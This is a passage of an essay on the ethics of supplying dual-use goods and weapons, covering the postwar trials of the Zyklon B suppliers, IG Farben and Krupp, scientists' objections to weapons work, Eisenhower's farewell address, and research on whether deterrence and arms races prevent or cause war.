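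### A pesticide as a murder weapon

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three German businessmen over the sale of Zyklon B, a dual-use pesticide that was 99 per cent prussic acid. Germans had long used it to kill vermin in barracks, ships and public buildings, especially the lice that spread typhus. At Auschwitz the SS, which ran the concentration camps, used it to murder people in gas chambers. The prosecutor said that Zyklon B had killed four and a half million people there. Historians now estimate that about 1.1 million people died at Auschwitz from all causes, most of them Jews.

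Tesch & Stabenow was the exclusive agent for Zyklon B east of the Elbe, and the manufacturers shipped orders directly to its customers. The accused were Bruno Tesch, the firm's owner, Karl Weinbacher, his deputy, and Joachim Drosihn, the senior gassing technician. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, a report of the proceedings, they were charged with supplying the poison gas used to kill Allied nationals in the camps, knowing that this was its purpose.

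The evidence that Tesch knew the gas was being used to kill people came mainly from his own staff. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in autumn 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with army leaders, who had complained that burying growing numbers of Jews after shooting them was unhygienic. According to Sehm, Tesch had proposed releasing prussic acid in an enclosed space, as he did with vermin, and had promised to train SS men in the method. Sehm wrote down the details but burned his note the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer recalled Tesch telling her in about June 1942 that the gas was killing human beings, and said he had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied everything, and his lawyer asked why such a careful man would have left a state secret in an open file.

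The prosecution produced no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew, but argued that he ran the firm alone for some 200 days a year, had access to Tesch's reports and must have noticed the deliveries to Auschwitz, the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943. Drosihn had visited three other camps and said he had once told Tesch that he saw things there contrary to human dignity, but he had no part in sales. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries, he was not guilty, whatever he knew. The court acquitted Drosihn and convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, whom the British hanged.

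Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime, even if Tesch knew something of its misuse. The court gave no reasons for convicting him, but the conviction implies that a material's legitimate uses did not excuse a seller who knew it was being misused.

Because Zyklon B was also used for delousing, it was harder to prove that its suppliers knew it was being used to kill people. Weinbacher's lawyer said that killing people took far less gas than killing insects, so the amount needed to murder even a million people would not have stood out among the delousing orders. If he was right, the size of the deliveries proved little, and Weinbacher's death sentence rested on a weak inference about what a man in his job must have learned.

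After the verdict, Tesch's lawyer pleaded that the SS would certainly have achieved its aims by other means. This was the inconsequence argument applied to mass murder, and it did not save Tesch. Weinbacher's lawyer said that if his client had refused to supply the gas, the SS would have handed him to the Gestapo, the secret police.

### IG Farben and Krupp

In 1947 and 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried twenty-three directors and managers of IG Farben. The main charges were planning and waging aggressive war, plundering occupied countries, and using slave labour. The slave-labour count also covered the supply of Zyklon B. Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, the company that marketed the gas, and three of the accused sat on its board.

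The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) records that the judges acquitted all three Degesch board members, although they were convinced that the company's gas had killed camp inmates. The evidence did not show that the three had influenced Degesch's management or known much about how customers used its products. Large deliveries to the camps were not enough to prove knowledge of the killings, because crowded and insanitary camps needed a lot of insecticide. Degesch's manager, Gerhard Peters, testified that he had learned of the killings in 1943 from a visitor who first swore him to secrecy on pain of death. Weinbacher's daily control of orders was better evidence of knowledge than a seat on a board, but the Nuremberg judges also seem to have demanded more proof than the Hamburg court did.

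The judges also acquitted Farben's managers over typhus drugs and vaccines that SS doctors had tested on deliberately infected prisoners. Farben had stopped sending drugs to those doctors as soon as it suspected them of wrongdoing. A company doing due diligence today would hope to do the same.

The judges said that the charge of aggressive war depended on what the defendants knew. Carl Krauch, the lead defendant, had held important government posts as well as his position at Farben, but there was no evidence that anyone had told him of Hitler's plans. The International Military Tribunal, which had tried the Nazi leaders, had already ruled that rearmament was not in itself a crime. The Farben judges added that men from the chemical industry could not tell whether Germany was arming beyond its defensive needs, since that depended partly on how strong its neighbours were.

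This reasoning is weaker for the years after September 1939, when German armies were invading one country after another. For that period the judges relied on the concern that punishment would have no clear limit. If people who did not make policy could be guilty of waging aggressive war, they wrote, the crime would extend to the private soldier, the farmer who grew more food for the army and the housewife who saved fats for munitions. They would not force a citizen to judge in the heat of war whether his government was right, when wrongly supporting it would make him a criminal and wrongly opposing it would make him a traitor.

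A Farben director contributed far more than a housewife and was better placed to understand what he was contributing to. A court could have drawn a line between them by rank or by the size of the contribution, although prosecutors would then have had wide discretion over whom to punish. The judges' caution makes sense as a limit on criminal law, but it is less persuasive about moral blame, which can be a matter of degree.

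The tribunal judged Farben more harshly for how it had run its plants. It convicted Krauch and four others over their use of forced labourers, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates, most notoriously at the synthetic-rubber works Farben built at Auschwitz. The five said the state had compelled them. The judges accepted that open refusal would have brought drastic retaliation, but found that the five had taken the initiative in obtaining prisoners and knew how the prisoners suffered. Including those guilty of plunder, the tribunal convicted thirteen men, with sentences starting at eighteen months.

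Another American tribunal tried Alfried Krupp, the last private owner of the family arms firm, and eleven of its officials. It dismissed the charges of aggressive war in April 1948 without requiring the defendants to answer them. According to *The Krupp Trial*, the judges wanted proof that the accused had armed Germany as part of Hitler's plans for war, though they did not rule out convicting industrialists of this crime. They also noted that the International Military Tribunal had acquitted Albert Speer, the minister who ran German arms production from 1942, on the same kind of charge.

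William Wilkins, one of the three judges, came close to disagreeing. He was convinced that the defendants knew the firm's basic policy by the time they reached its highest posts. In his opinion, printed in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal Volume IX*, he called the evidence against some of them "extraordinarily strong" and said he was giving them the benefit of "a very slight doubt". He voted to acquit because Alfried's father, Gustav Krupp, who was too ill to stand trial, had controlled the firm until 1943.

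The tribunal convicted six of the twelve of plunder and eleven of using slave labour. It rejected their plea of necessity, citing the firm's "ardent desire to employ forced labour". It added that if they had refused, Alfried Krupp would probably have lost nothing worse than his plant, and the others nothing worse than their jobs. The presiding judge believed that Ewald Loeser, the former head of finance, had belonged to the underground opposition to Hitler, but felt bound to find him guilty. Krupp was sentenced to twelve years in prison and lost his property. Early in 1951 the American high commissioner in Germany, John McCloy, released him and gave the property back.

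The trials punished people for knowingly supplying materials for murder, but not for making arms for an aggressor. A pesticide salesman was hanged, while the makers of guns and explosives were not punished for producing them. This looks perverse, particularly as the International Military Tribunal had called aggressive war the supreme international crime, but guns can be ordered for lawful defence, and Hitler had hidden his plans. Gassing prisoners had no lawful purpose, so a seller who knew about it knew enough to be guilty. An industrialist who knowingly armed Germany for a planned invasion might also have been guilty.

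American law already offered a way to judge what a seller knew. The Farben judges quoted *Direct Sales Company v. United States* (1943) in the defendants' favour, for the principle that knowing a buyer will break the law does not by itself make a seller part of the buyer's conspiracy. The Supreme Court had cleared suppliers of sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers on that ground in an earlier case. Yet in *Direct Sales* the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. Large purchases of sugar are ordinary, but morphine is a restricted drug, so the size of the orders helped to prove what the company knew. Zyklon B was as dangerous as morphine, but large orders for it had an innocent explanation.

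### Scientists who objected

The scientists who built the atomic bomb were never put on trial for it, but some of them questioned their own part in it. The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, grew out of a fear that Germany would build one first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt of this possibility. The argument from necessity is strong, because no country at war with Hitler could safely leave him with the only atomic bomb, and the scientists could not know for years that the German project was failing.

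Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory from Britain, accepted the argument that Germany's attempt to build an atomic bomb justified working on one. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project on grounds of conscience. By his later account, some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, others because they thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

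Another group stayed and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck and six colleagues at the University of Chicago urged the government to demonstrate the weapon in a desert or on a barren island before using it against Japan. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust countries would need to control nuclear weapons jointly, and would set off an arms race. Four senior physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Franck's group had almost no leverage by then, because the army would soon have its bomb whether or not they kept working.

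In February 1947, Stimson defended the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with a second argument from necessity. He wrote that an invasion of Japan might have caused more than a million American casualties. Historians have disputed both the figure and the assumption that invasion was the only alternative. Even if Stimson was right, he was justifying the use of a finished weapon against Japan, not the race with Germany to build it.

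Neither argument applied to weapons research in peacetime. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had worked willingly for the war effort and developed a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. His mathematics for predicting an aircraft's path was dual-use, because engineers can also use it to separate almost any signal from noise. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to help with a guided-missile project. Wiener refused and published his reply in the *Atlantic Monthly*.

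In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) acknowledged that scholars customarily shared information with anyone who seriously sought it, but argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was "not a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that the bomb's makers had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He thought guided missiles could be used only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

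Wiener conceded that the researcher could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his refusal would not stop the missile. He valued the refusal as a public protest that might help other scientists make up their own minds. This is a reasonable answer to the inconsequence argument, although it applies only to refusals that people hear about. His claim about missiles was weaker, because it fitted the German V-2 rocket, which could not reliably hit anything much smaller than a city, but not missiles for shooting down bombers, which would do the same job as the anti-aircraft guns he had worked to improve. He also dismissed the possibility that fear of retaliation could protect civilians.

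In *Pure Science*, an article in a Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) praised the refusal as honourable but thought it utopian. He argued that nobody could tell which discoveries would later prove useful to an army, so Wiener's rule would mean suppressing all of them. That is a real difficulty with dual-use knowledge, but Wiener was answering a man who had told him what the paper was for. Fenwick also accused Wiener of condemning missiles while condoning the bombing of cities from aircraft. This was unfair, because the letter rejects the bombing of defenceless peoples in general. His objection to Wiener's attacks on the military was stronger, since scientists had been the first to urge the atomic bomb on the armed services.

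Fenwick's best point was that important research now cost more than anyone but large companies and the government could pay. Harvard, MIT and Columbia had received more than $200 million in wartime research contracts. A mathematician could turn down military work and carry on with a pencil, but a physicist who needed a laboratory might have to choose between taking military money and giving up the research.

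### Eisenhower's farewell

President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general whose politics differed from Fenwick's, shared this worry about research money. His farewell address of 17 January 1961 is famous for warning about the "military-industrial complex", but he first explained why the United States needed a large arms industry.

In the National Archives' transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, Eisenhower said that American arms had to be "mighty, ready for instant action", so that no aggressor would risk its own destruction. American makers of ploughshares had once been able to make swords when needed, he said, but the country could no longer risk improvising and had been "compelled to create a permanent armaments industry of vast proportions". Detroit had converted its car factories in 1942, but a nuclear war might be over before anyone retooled an assembly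 line. Eisenhower exaggerated when he said that the country had had no armaments industry before the Second World War, since Colt and Electric Boat were already in business. But the scale was new. Three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and the country spent more on its military each year than the net income of all its corporations.

Eisenhower called this development an "imperative need" but warned that government had to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", by the complex. His concern about unsought influence set his warning apart from much of the anger of the 1930s, when a critic of the merchants of death could point to an agent who had bribed a minister or planted a war scare. Unsought influence can arise without such an agent. A general may want a better bomber, its manufacturer may want to keep skilled engineers employed,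 and a senator may want the factory's jobs for his state. All three may sincerely believe that the country needs the aircraft, and together they may get it built even if they are wrong.

The contrast with the 1930s is incomplete, because *Fortune* had also written about incentives and the Nye Committee had criticised the ties between companies and the armed services. But Eisenhower did not propose to nationalise arms companies or punish their owners, and relied instead on "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" to restrain the military and its suppliers. Limits on profit would not have been enough, because the general and the senator in the example are not trying to make a profit.

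Eisenhower also feared that federal money might come to dominate the country's scholars, and said a government contract was becoming "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". Wiener had worried about scientists serving soldiers, while Eisenhower thought scientists might also gain too much power themselves, and that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite".

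Eisenhower did not explain how citizens could tell unwarranted influence from sound advice. An editor's introduction to his *Farewell Address (1961)* says that critics can fault him for overlooking how his own administration's nuclear weapons policy had helped the military-industrial complex grow. The National Archives credits him with slowing the push for higher military spending. Both may be true, since the defense industry grew during his presidency even though he resisted some of its demands.

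The warning applies more directly to what companies do to win orders, such as lobbying for weapons the armed forces have not requested, than to the sales themselves. It does not imply that any particular sale is wrong, and an engineer could accept all of it and still design missiles. It also carries a risk, because people who blame a system may stop holding anyone in it responsible. Eisenhower did not think arms were enough to secure peace. He called disarmament "a continuing imperative" and said he was laying down his responsibilities for it "with a definite sense of disappointment".

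## Deterrence and the claim that strong armed forces keep the peace, from 1945

President Eisenhower wanted American arms to be so strong that no aggressor would risk an attack. Strategists call this deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. The idea is far older than the atomic bomb, and people still quote the Roman writer Vegetius's advice that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from then on would have to be to avert them.

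Deterrence gave suppliers a better moral defence than the neutral merchant had. A firm whose weapons prevent a war does some good for people in both countries. Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of the software company Palantir revived this argument for their own industry in 2025. Its strength depends on whether strong armed forces do prevent wars, and on how far that justifies any particular sale.

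### When an attack pays

In the simplest form of the argument, an attack is a gamble. The attacker's expected gain is p × V − C, where V is the value of the prize, p is the attacker's chance of winning it, and C is the cost of the war to the attacker, win or lose. The attacker attacks when the expected gain is positive.

Suppose a government values its neighbour's border province at 100, gives itself an even chance of taking it, and expects losses worth 30 from the war. Its expected gain from attacking is 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20, so it has reason to attack. The neighbour then buys anti-tank missiles and fortifies the border. The government's chance of winning falls to 0.3 and its expected losses rise to 40, so its expected gain becomes 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10. It doesn't attack, and the missiles have protected the province without being fired.

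Defences that lower p make an attack likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Nuclear weapons mostly raise C, which is deterrence by punishment. A nuclear missile cannot hold a province, but it can destroy the attacker's cities, a loss that would outweigh the gain of any province. Alfred Nobel had hoped that explosives would deter war in a similar way.

This calculation is weak because nobody outside the attacker's government knows V. If the attacker's leader considers the province sacred and values it at 200, the stronger defence is not enough, because 0.3 × 200 − 40 is again 20. A defender can therefore never be sure how much strength is enough, and its suppliers always have a reason to recommend more.

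### Protecting allies, and the peace of the strongest

A strong state can also protect others, if an attacker believes it will fight for them. In the earlier example, attacking the neighbour was worth 20 before it bought its missiles. Suppose that a powerful ally's help would cut the attacker's chance of winning to 0.1 and raise its losses to 60, making the attack worth −50. The attacker does not know whether the ally will come, but attacking has a negative expected value once the attacker puts that chance above about 29 per cent, since 0.71 × 20 roughly equals 0.29 × 50.

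A promise can therefore deter even if the attacker thinks it will probably be broken, but the attacker must see some chance that it will be kept. This is why allies often want the protector's soldiers stationed in their countries. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack that killed thousands of Americans would have been hard for the American government to ignore.

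A more ambitious claim is that the world is most stable when one state is much stronger than the rest, because rivals do not challenge it and the countries it protects have less need to arm against one another. West Germany and Japan, for example, relied on American protection and never built nuclear weapons. Supporters of this view say American power is why wars between states have been rare since 1945. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces, also called such wars rare in a report written after armed conflict in general spiked in 2014 and 2015, but before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

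Military dominance can keep the peace and still be unjust. Soviet power stopped Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia from fighting one another for forty years, and Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. A supplier to the Soviet army could have claimed to serve stability, but that claim has moral weight only when the stability preserves something worth having, such as the secure territory and common life that Michael Walzer thought a state's borders should protect.

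### The security dilemma

The best-known objection is the security dilemma. The neighbour in the example bought its missiles for defence, but the government across the border cannot be sure of this, and may take fright and arm in response. Basil Zaharoff had exploited this dilemma when he sold submarines first to Greece and then to Turkey. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of the problem.

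In the formula, a government that does not attack gains and loses nothing. But if it believes its neighbour will invade in three years, and expects to lose 25 when that happens, a war now at −10 looks better. The missiles that made conquest unprofitable could therefore also make a preventive war attractive, by making a government fear invasion.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was more severe for some states than for others. He compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. States are more likely to cooperate when being cheated would do them little harm, when cheating would gain them little, and when each expects the other to cooperate. A country surrounded by wide seas can risk trusting its neighbours a little, because it would survive a mistake.

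He then added two conditions that depend on geography and technology. One is whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and the other is whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. The world is most dangerous when attack is easier and the weapons look alike, because states must arm early and cannot show that they mean no harm. It is safest when defence is easier and states can buy fortifications that plainly threaten nobody. Beliefs about these conditions matter as well as the facts. In 1914 Europe's generals thought that the side which attacked first would win, and planned accordingly, but machine guns and trenches favoured the defence.

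Suppliers of dual-use goods can seldom assure a worried neighbouring country that their products will not be used to invade it. Truck engines, satellite images and cloud storage are as useful to an army entering another country's territory as to one defending its own. A company that pours concrete for border fortifications can more easily give that assurance.

The usual reply is that the security dilemma describes states that would both be content with peace. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) presents it that way, as an explanation of how states with fundamentally compatible goals still end up competing and at war. When one side wants conquest, there is no misunderstanding to clear up. Hitler did not invade Poland because Polish rearmament had alarmed him, and a weaker Poland would not have reassured him. The dilemma and the reply are each right about some conflicts,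 but a government often cannot tell whether its rival is frightened or wants conquest, and the policy that suits the first kind of rival is wrong for the second.

### Error, accident and temptation

Military strength deters only attackers who know about it. If the attacker wrongly believes it still has an even chance against the improved defences, it expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 and attacks, although its true expected gain is −10. Such mistakes are common. Frederick, Watts and colleagues note in a 2020 RAND study, *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, that national leaders have routinely misread how adversaries would react to American signals of resolve. Weakness can also cause mistakes, because an aggressor who sees an undefended border may be too confident about everything else.

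Nuclear weapons add the danger of an accident. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The absence of a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 46 per cent.

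The risk of accidents does not necessarily favour smaller conventional forces. In Schram's mathematical model, in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, conventional arms affect both the balance of power and how long a war lasts, which in turn affects how likely it is to slip into a nuclear exchange. He found, from the model rather than from historical evidence, that taking the nuclear risk into account may call for larger conventional forces. Some military products also make accidents less likely, including reliable warning radars and secure telephone lines between capitals.

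Temptation is a more serious problem for suppliers, because the state tempted to attack is their own customer. A state that armed for defence may find that attacking has become worthwhile. Suppose such a state has long wanted a disputed island that it values at 50. Before it armed, it had a 0.4 chance of taking the island and expected losses of 30, so an attack was worth −10. With better weapons, its chance is 0.7 and its expected losses are 25, so an attack is worth 10, even though it wants the island no more than before.

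Defenders of strong armed forces answer that parliaments, courts and voters restrain some states much better than others. That is true, but it means that strength is good only in states that are well restrained, a narrower claim than Vegetius made. Democracies also start wars. Few governments could have invaded Iraq from the other side of the world in 2003, and the American government could because it had spent decades building forces meant largely to deter others.

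### What happened after arms races

Researchers have tried to settle the question with statistics. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers to see whether the two sides had been in an arms race beforehand. His index multiplied the growth rates of the two sides' military spending, so that it would be high only if both were arming fast. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71.

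Paul Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983) repeated Wallace's test on major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 and found hardly any relationship between arms races and escalation. Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's measure, which might also have counted build-ups by one side alone. Most of the support for Wallace's result came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into many separate disputes. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) then combined different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes, and found a positive link in every combination, even without the most controversial cases from the world wars. Miller (2025) compared these results for a statistics class and added his own test of 2,324 confrontations between rival states.

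| Study | Disputes ending in war after an arms race | Disputes ending in war without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one of several tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Statisticians check whether such a gap could be luck by working out how many wars would have followed arms races if arms races made no difference. In Sample's test, 31 of 257 disputes became wars. If arms races were irrelevant, about six of those wars should have followed an arms race, but 14 did. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in ten thousand. In Diehl's test, just under two wars should have followed an arms race and three did, a difference that could easily be chance.

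Miller is openly partisan, calling the idea that mutual arming keeps the peace "laughably simplistic", and he warns that his measure of military build-ups is unfinished. But he also observes that, although Wallace's critics showed that Wallace had exaggerated, none of these tests found fewer wars after both sides had armed, the result Vegetius would have predicted. Believers in "peace through strength" will find that hard to answer.

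Miller's data do not show that arms races are a leading cause of war either. Of the 95 confrontations that followed a mutual build-up, 75 stopped short of war, and 180 of the 200 wars began without such a build-up. A state can also be a strong defender without being in an arms race, because a rival that is too far behind may give up, and such cases are not counted as races.

### States arm when they expect to fight

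A more basic problem is that governments arm against enemies, whom they are more likely to fight whether they arm or not. This selection effect can make a helpful policy look harmful.

Arming can reduce the risk of war even when armed disputes lead to war more often than unarmed ones, if states arm mostly in the more dangerous disputes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 bitter disputes and 1,000 mild ones, arming lowers the chance of war from 30 to 20 per cent in a bitter dispute and from 5 to 3 per cent in a mild one. If the two sides arm in 800 of the bitter disputes but only 100 of the mild ones, there will be 163 wars in the 900 armed disputes (18 per cent) and 105 in the 1,100 unarmed disputes (just under 10 per cent). Anyone who saw only the totals would conclude that arming nearly doubled the risk of war. The invented totals are not very far from Miller's real ones.

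The real figures may instead reflect arms races that do cause wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, therefore asked researchers to stop repeating the correlation and find out whether it was direct, indirect or spurious. That is still the right question, but researchers cannot answer it from a table of disputes alone.

Deterrence is also hard to observe when it works. All these tests start with a dispute that has already broken out, so they miss cases where a country's army was so strong that nobody threatened it. Arms makers can therefore claim credit for every peaceful year, and no one can prove them wrong.

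### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons should be the easiest test of deterrence, because an attacker risks so much damage. Robert Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) compared pairs of states and reported that the odds of war fell sharply when both had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and war were more likely when only one had them.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reported in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted results* (2013) that a computational error in earlier work had inflated the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons by a factor of several million. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they wrote that the earlier work implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that such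 pairs were not significantly less likely to fight than others. However, few pairs of states have ever both had nuclear weapons, and wars are rare, so the lack of a significant effect does not prove that there is none.

Bell and Miller also found that when only one of two states had nuclear weapons, the pair had more low-level conflict, though not more wars, apparently because states expand their interests once they have the bomb. This supports the worry about temptation. Suh (2023) disagreed in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*. Bell and Miller had pooled every possible pair of states, as though all pairs were alike apart from the variables they measured. When Suh allowed for other differences between pairs, the emboldening effect became unreliable, but a deterrent effect remained, with other states less likely to start military disputes with nuclear-armed ones.

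Nuclear weapons have not deterred every attacker. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. The attackers seem to have judged, correctly, that their opponents would not use nuclear weapons over what was at stake.

Nuclear weapons may also encourage small wars, because two states that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight on a smaller scale. Theorists call this the stability–instability paradox. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, the following year. They have had several armed crises since, most recently in 2025, but no full-scale war. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling* uses the conflicts of 2025 to argue that nuclear weapons now embolden states to use limited conventional force. This is plausible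 for Kashmir, but a few cases from one year cannot show whether there would have been less fighting without nuclear weapons, or much more.

Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, tested a similar idea on a larger scale. They added indirect conflicts to the usual data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but they armed opposing sides in Angola and Afghanistan. Deaths in those wars do not count against deterrence in a study that looks only at direct wars. Much of the fighting depended on weapons that one of the two had supplied, so supplying rifles may have done less to keep the peace than supplying nuclear missiles.

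Nuclear weapons probably don't affect every state in the same way. A preprint from August 2026, *Nuclear weapons and territorial disputes*, notes that some nuclear-armed states have dropped territorial claims and signed peace treaties while others have invaded and annexed land. It explains the difference by arguing that a state with the bomb can stop relying on conquered land for its safety, and so can be pragmatic about territory.

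Selection also complicates the debate over whether nuclear threats can force an opponent to give something up. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) criticise both sides for taking too little account of it. A government that fears a nuclear-armed rival may concede before the rival makes any threat. The threats that are made are then mostly aimed at stubborn opponents, so their poor record is little guide to how often governments concede without being threatened.

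### Alliances, bases and military aid

The evidence on alliances is somewhat more favourable to deterrence. Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that a state was less likely to become the target of a military dispute if others had promised to defend it. Promises to help an attacker, or to stay neutral, made a dispute more likely. This pattern fits deterrence theory. She and Jesse Johnson later reached a similar conclusion about defence pacts using records from 1816 to 2001.

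Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers argued that defensive alliances provoke conflict. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* uses a formal model to separate provocation from deterrence, and concludes that both sides of the debate had included cases that did not belong in the test. After re-examining both sets of data, it suggests that alliances provoke conflict only when the opposing countries have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it when they have such a history. One possible reason is that an old enemy learns nothing new about its neighbours' intentions from a pact against it, whereas a pact against a country with no existing disputes may start a conflict.

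American troops abroad seem to have mixed effects. In *U.S. Presence and the Incidence of Conflict*, another RAND study, O'Mahony, Priebe and colleagues analysed deployments since the Second World War. They found that where American troops were nearby, there were fewer wars between states and America's allies started fewer disputes. But there were also more threats and shows of force, and the United States itself started more disputes. They suggest that Washington may have sent troops to places where it already expected trouble, which would be another selection effect.

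The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose writers have called for closing American bases overseas, saw the study as partly supporting its view. It noted that the researchers admitted they could not establish causation or account for other reasons why wars between states had become rarer. It accepted that the study gave good evidence that the bases restrain allies, but stressed the higher likelihood of low-level conflict. Both points are fair, although threats and shows of force do much less harm than war.

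The RAND study from 2020 examined more closely which forces deter. Since 1946, about two-thirds of international crises have escalated to major clashes or war, but little more than a quarter did so when the United States sent forces to the area during the crisis. None did after it sent ground troops. Frederick and colleagues urge caution because there were only about two dozen such deployments. The United States may also have avoided crises that already looked hopeless, which would make the deployments look more effective than they were. The countries it supported were no more likely to get what they wanted from the crisis.

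For forces stationed abroad in normal times, the researchers found the clearest deterrent effect for tanks and other heavy ground forces, and little if any for aircraft and ships. They sensibly suggest that forces that can leave quickly are a weaker sign of commitment, and that their effects are harder to measure. The US Army commissioned the study, which doesn't make the result wrong, but a navy or an aircraft company would want someone else to repeat it. If the result is correct, two firms that supply the same government could be making very different contributions to peace.

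Evidence about weapons and aid sent to other countries is the closest to a supplier's own business, and it is the least encouraging. O'Mahony and colleagues found no consistent link between American military assistance and wars between states, but they did find more repression by recipient governments and perhaps more civil war. *Reforming Security Sector Assistance for Africa* (2018) reports that American security aid appears to have made civil wars in Africa more common during the Cold War and to have had little or no net effect on political violence there since.

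Aid differs from a commercial sale because it often includes training and goes to governments that Washington wants to keep in power. Oliver Pamp and colleagues (2018), in *The Build-up of Coercive Capacities*, studied arms imports directly and tried to account for governments buying weapons when they expect a rebellion. They concluded that imports do not cause civil wars by themselves but make them more likely in countries where conditions are already bad. Suppliers may have the most reason to hesitate about selling to these countries, whose governments may also want weapons the most.

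### From a strong army to a justified sale

Taken together, the research gives deterrence moderate support. Believable promises of defence seem to prevent some attacks, and so do heavy forces near a threatened ally. Mutual arms races do not appear to make anyone safer. Someone who accepts all of this could still ask why it permits a particular firm to sell a particular product. Even philosophers who start from a right to security need some way to get from the state's right to the supplier's permission. The argument needs at least four further premises:

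1. The buyer is a legitimate state that can be expected to use force mainly for defence or another just cause.
2. The product adds to that state's defence.
3. The likely misuse of the product is tolerable compared with the protection it gives.
4. There is no better way to provide the protection.

Weapons can remain usable after the government that controls them has lost its legitimacy in the seller's eyes. The United States sold Iran dozens of F-14 fighter aircraft when the Shah was an ally. After the 1979 revolution, the aircraft belonged to a government that held American diplomats hostage and later used the aircraft against Iraq, which had invaded Iran. A seller has to judge the buyer's likely future as well as its present, and may judge it too favorably or too harshly.

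No defender knows exactly how close the enemy is to attacking, so every useful addition to its forces reduces the risk a little. The effect of a single product is easy to exaggerate, though. If an attack is worth −10 to the enemy, it does not become worthwhile because one firm withholds a component that would have lowered that value by two, and most single sales likewise would not change the enemy's decision. The maker of a good air-defence radar still deserves some credit for reducing the risk, but a shipyard that persuaded a legislature to buy a vessel the navy did not want deserves none, and the money may have come from something that would have helped.

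The risk of misuse depends on the product and on who in the government receives it. Armoured vehicles and surveillance software can easily be used against demonstrators, while anti-aircraft missiles are of little use for that purpose. The findings about repression suggest that some recipients of military aid do use it in similar ways. A firm cannot answer this concern by citing the country's need for deterrence, because a police unit that tracks dissidents may contribute nothing to deterrence.

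The security dilemma also matters when comparing a sale with its alternatives. If mines and short-range missiles would protect a threatened country as well as long-range bombers, they are the better choice because they frighten its neighbours less, and the bomber company cannot justify its sale by the country's need for defence. Similarly, a supplier has not shown that an unrestricted sale was necessary if it could have offered the same protection under terms that banned spying on civilians but did not try.

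## Napalm, missile defence and the reply that someone else would supply it, 1965 to 1990

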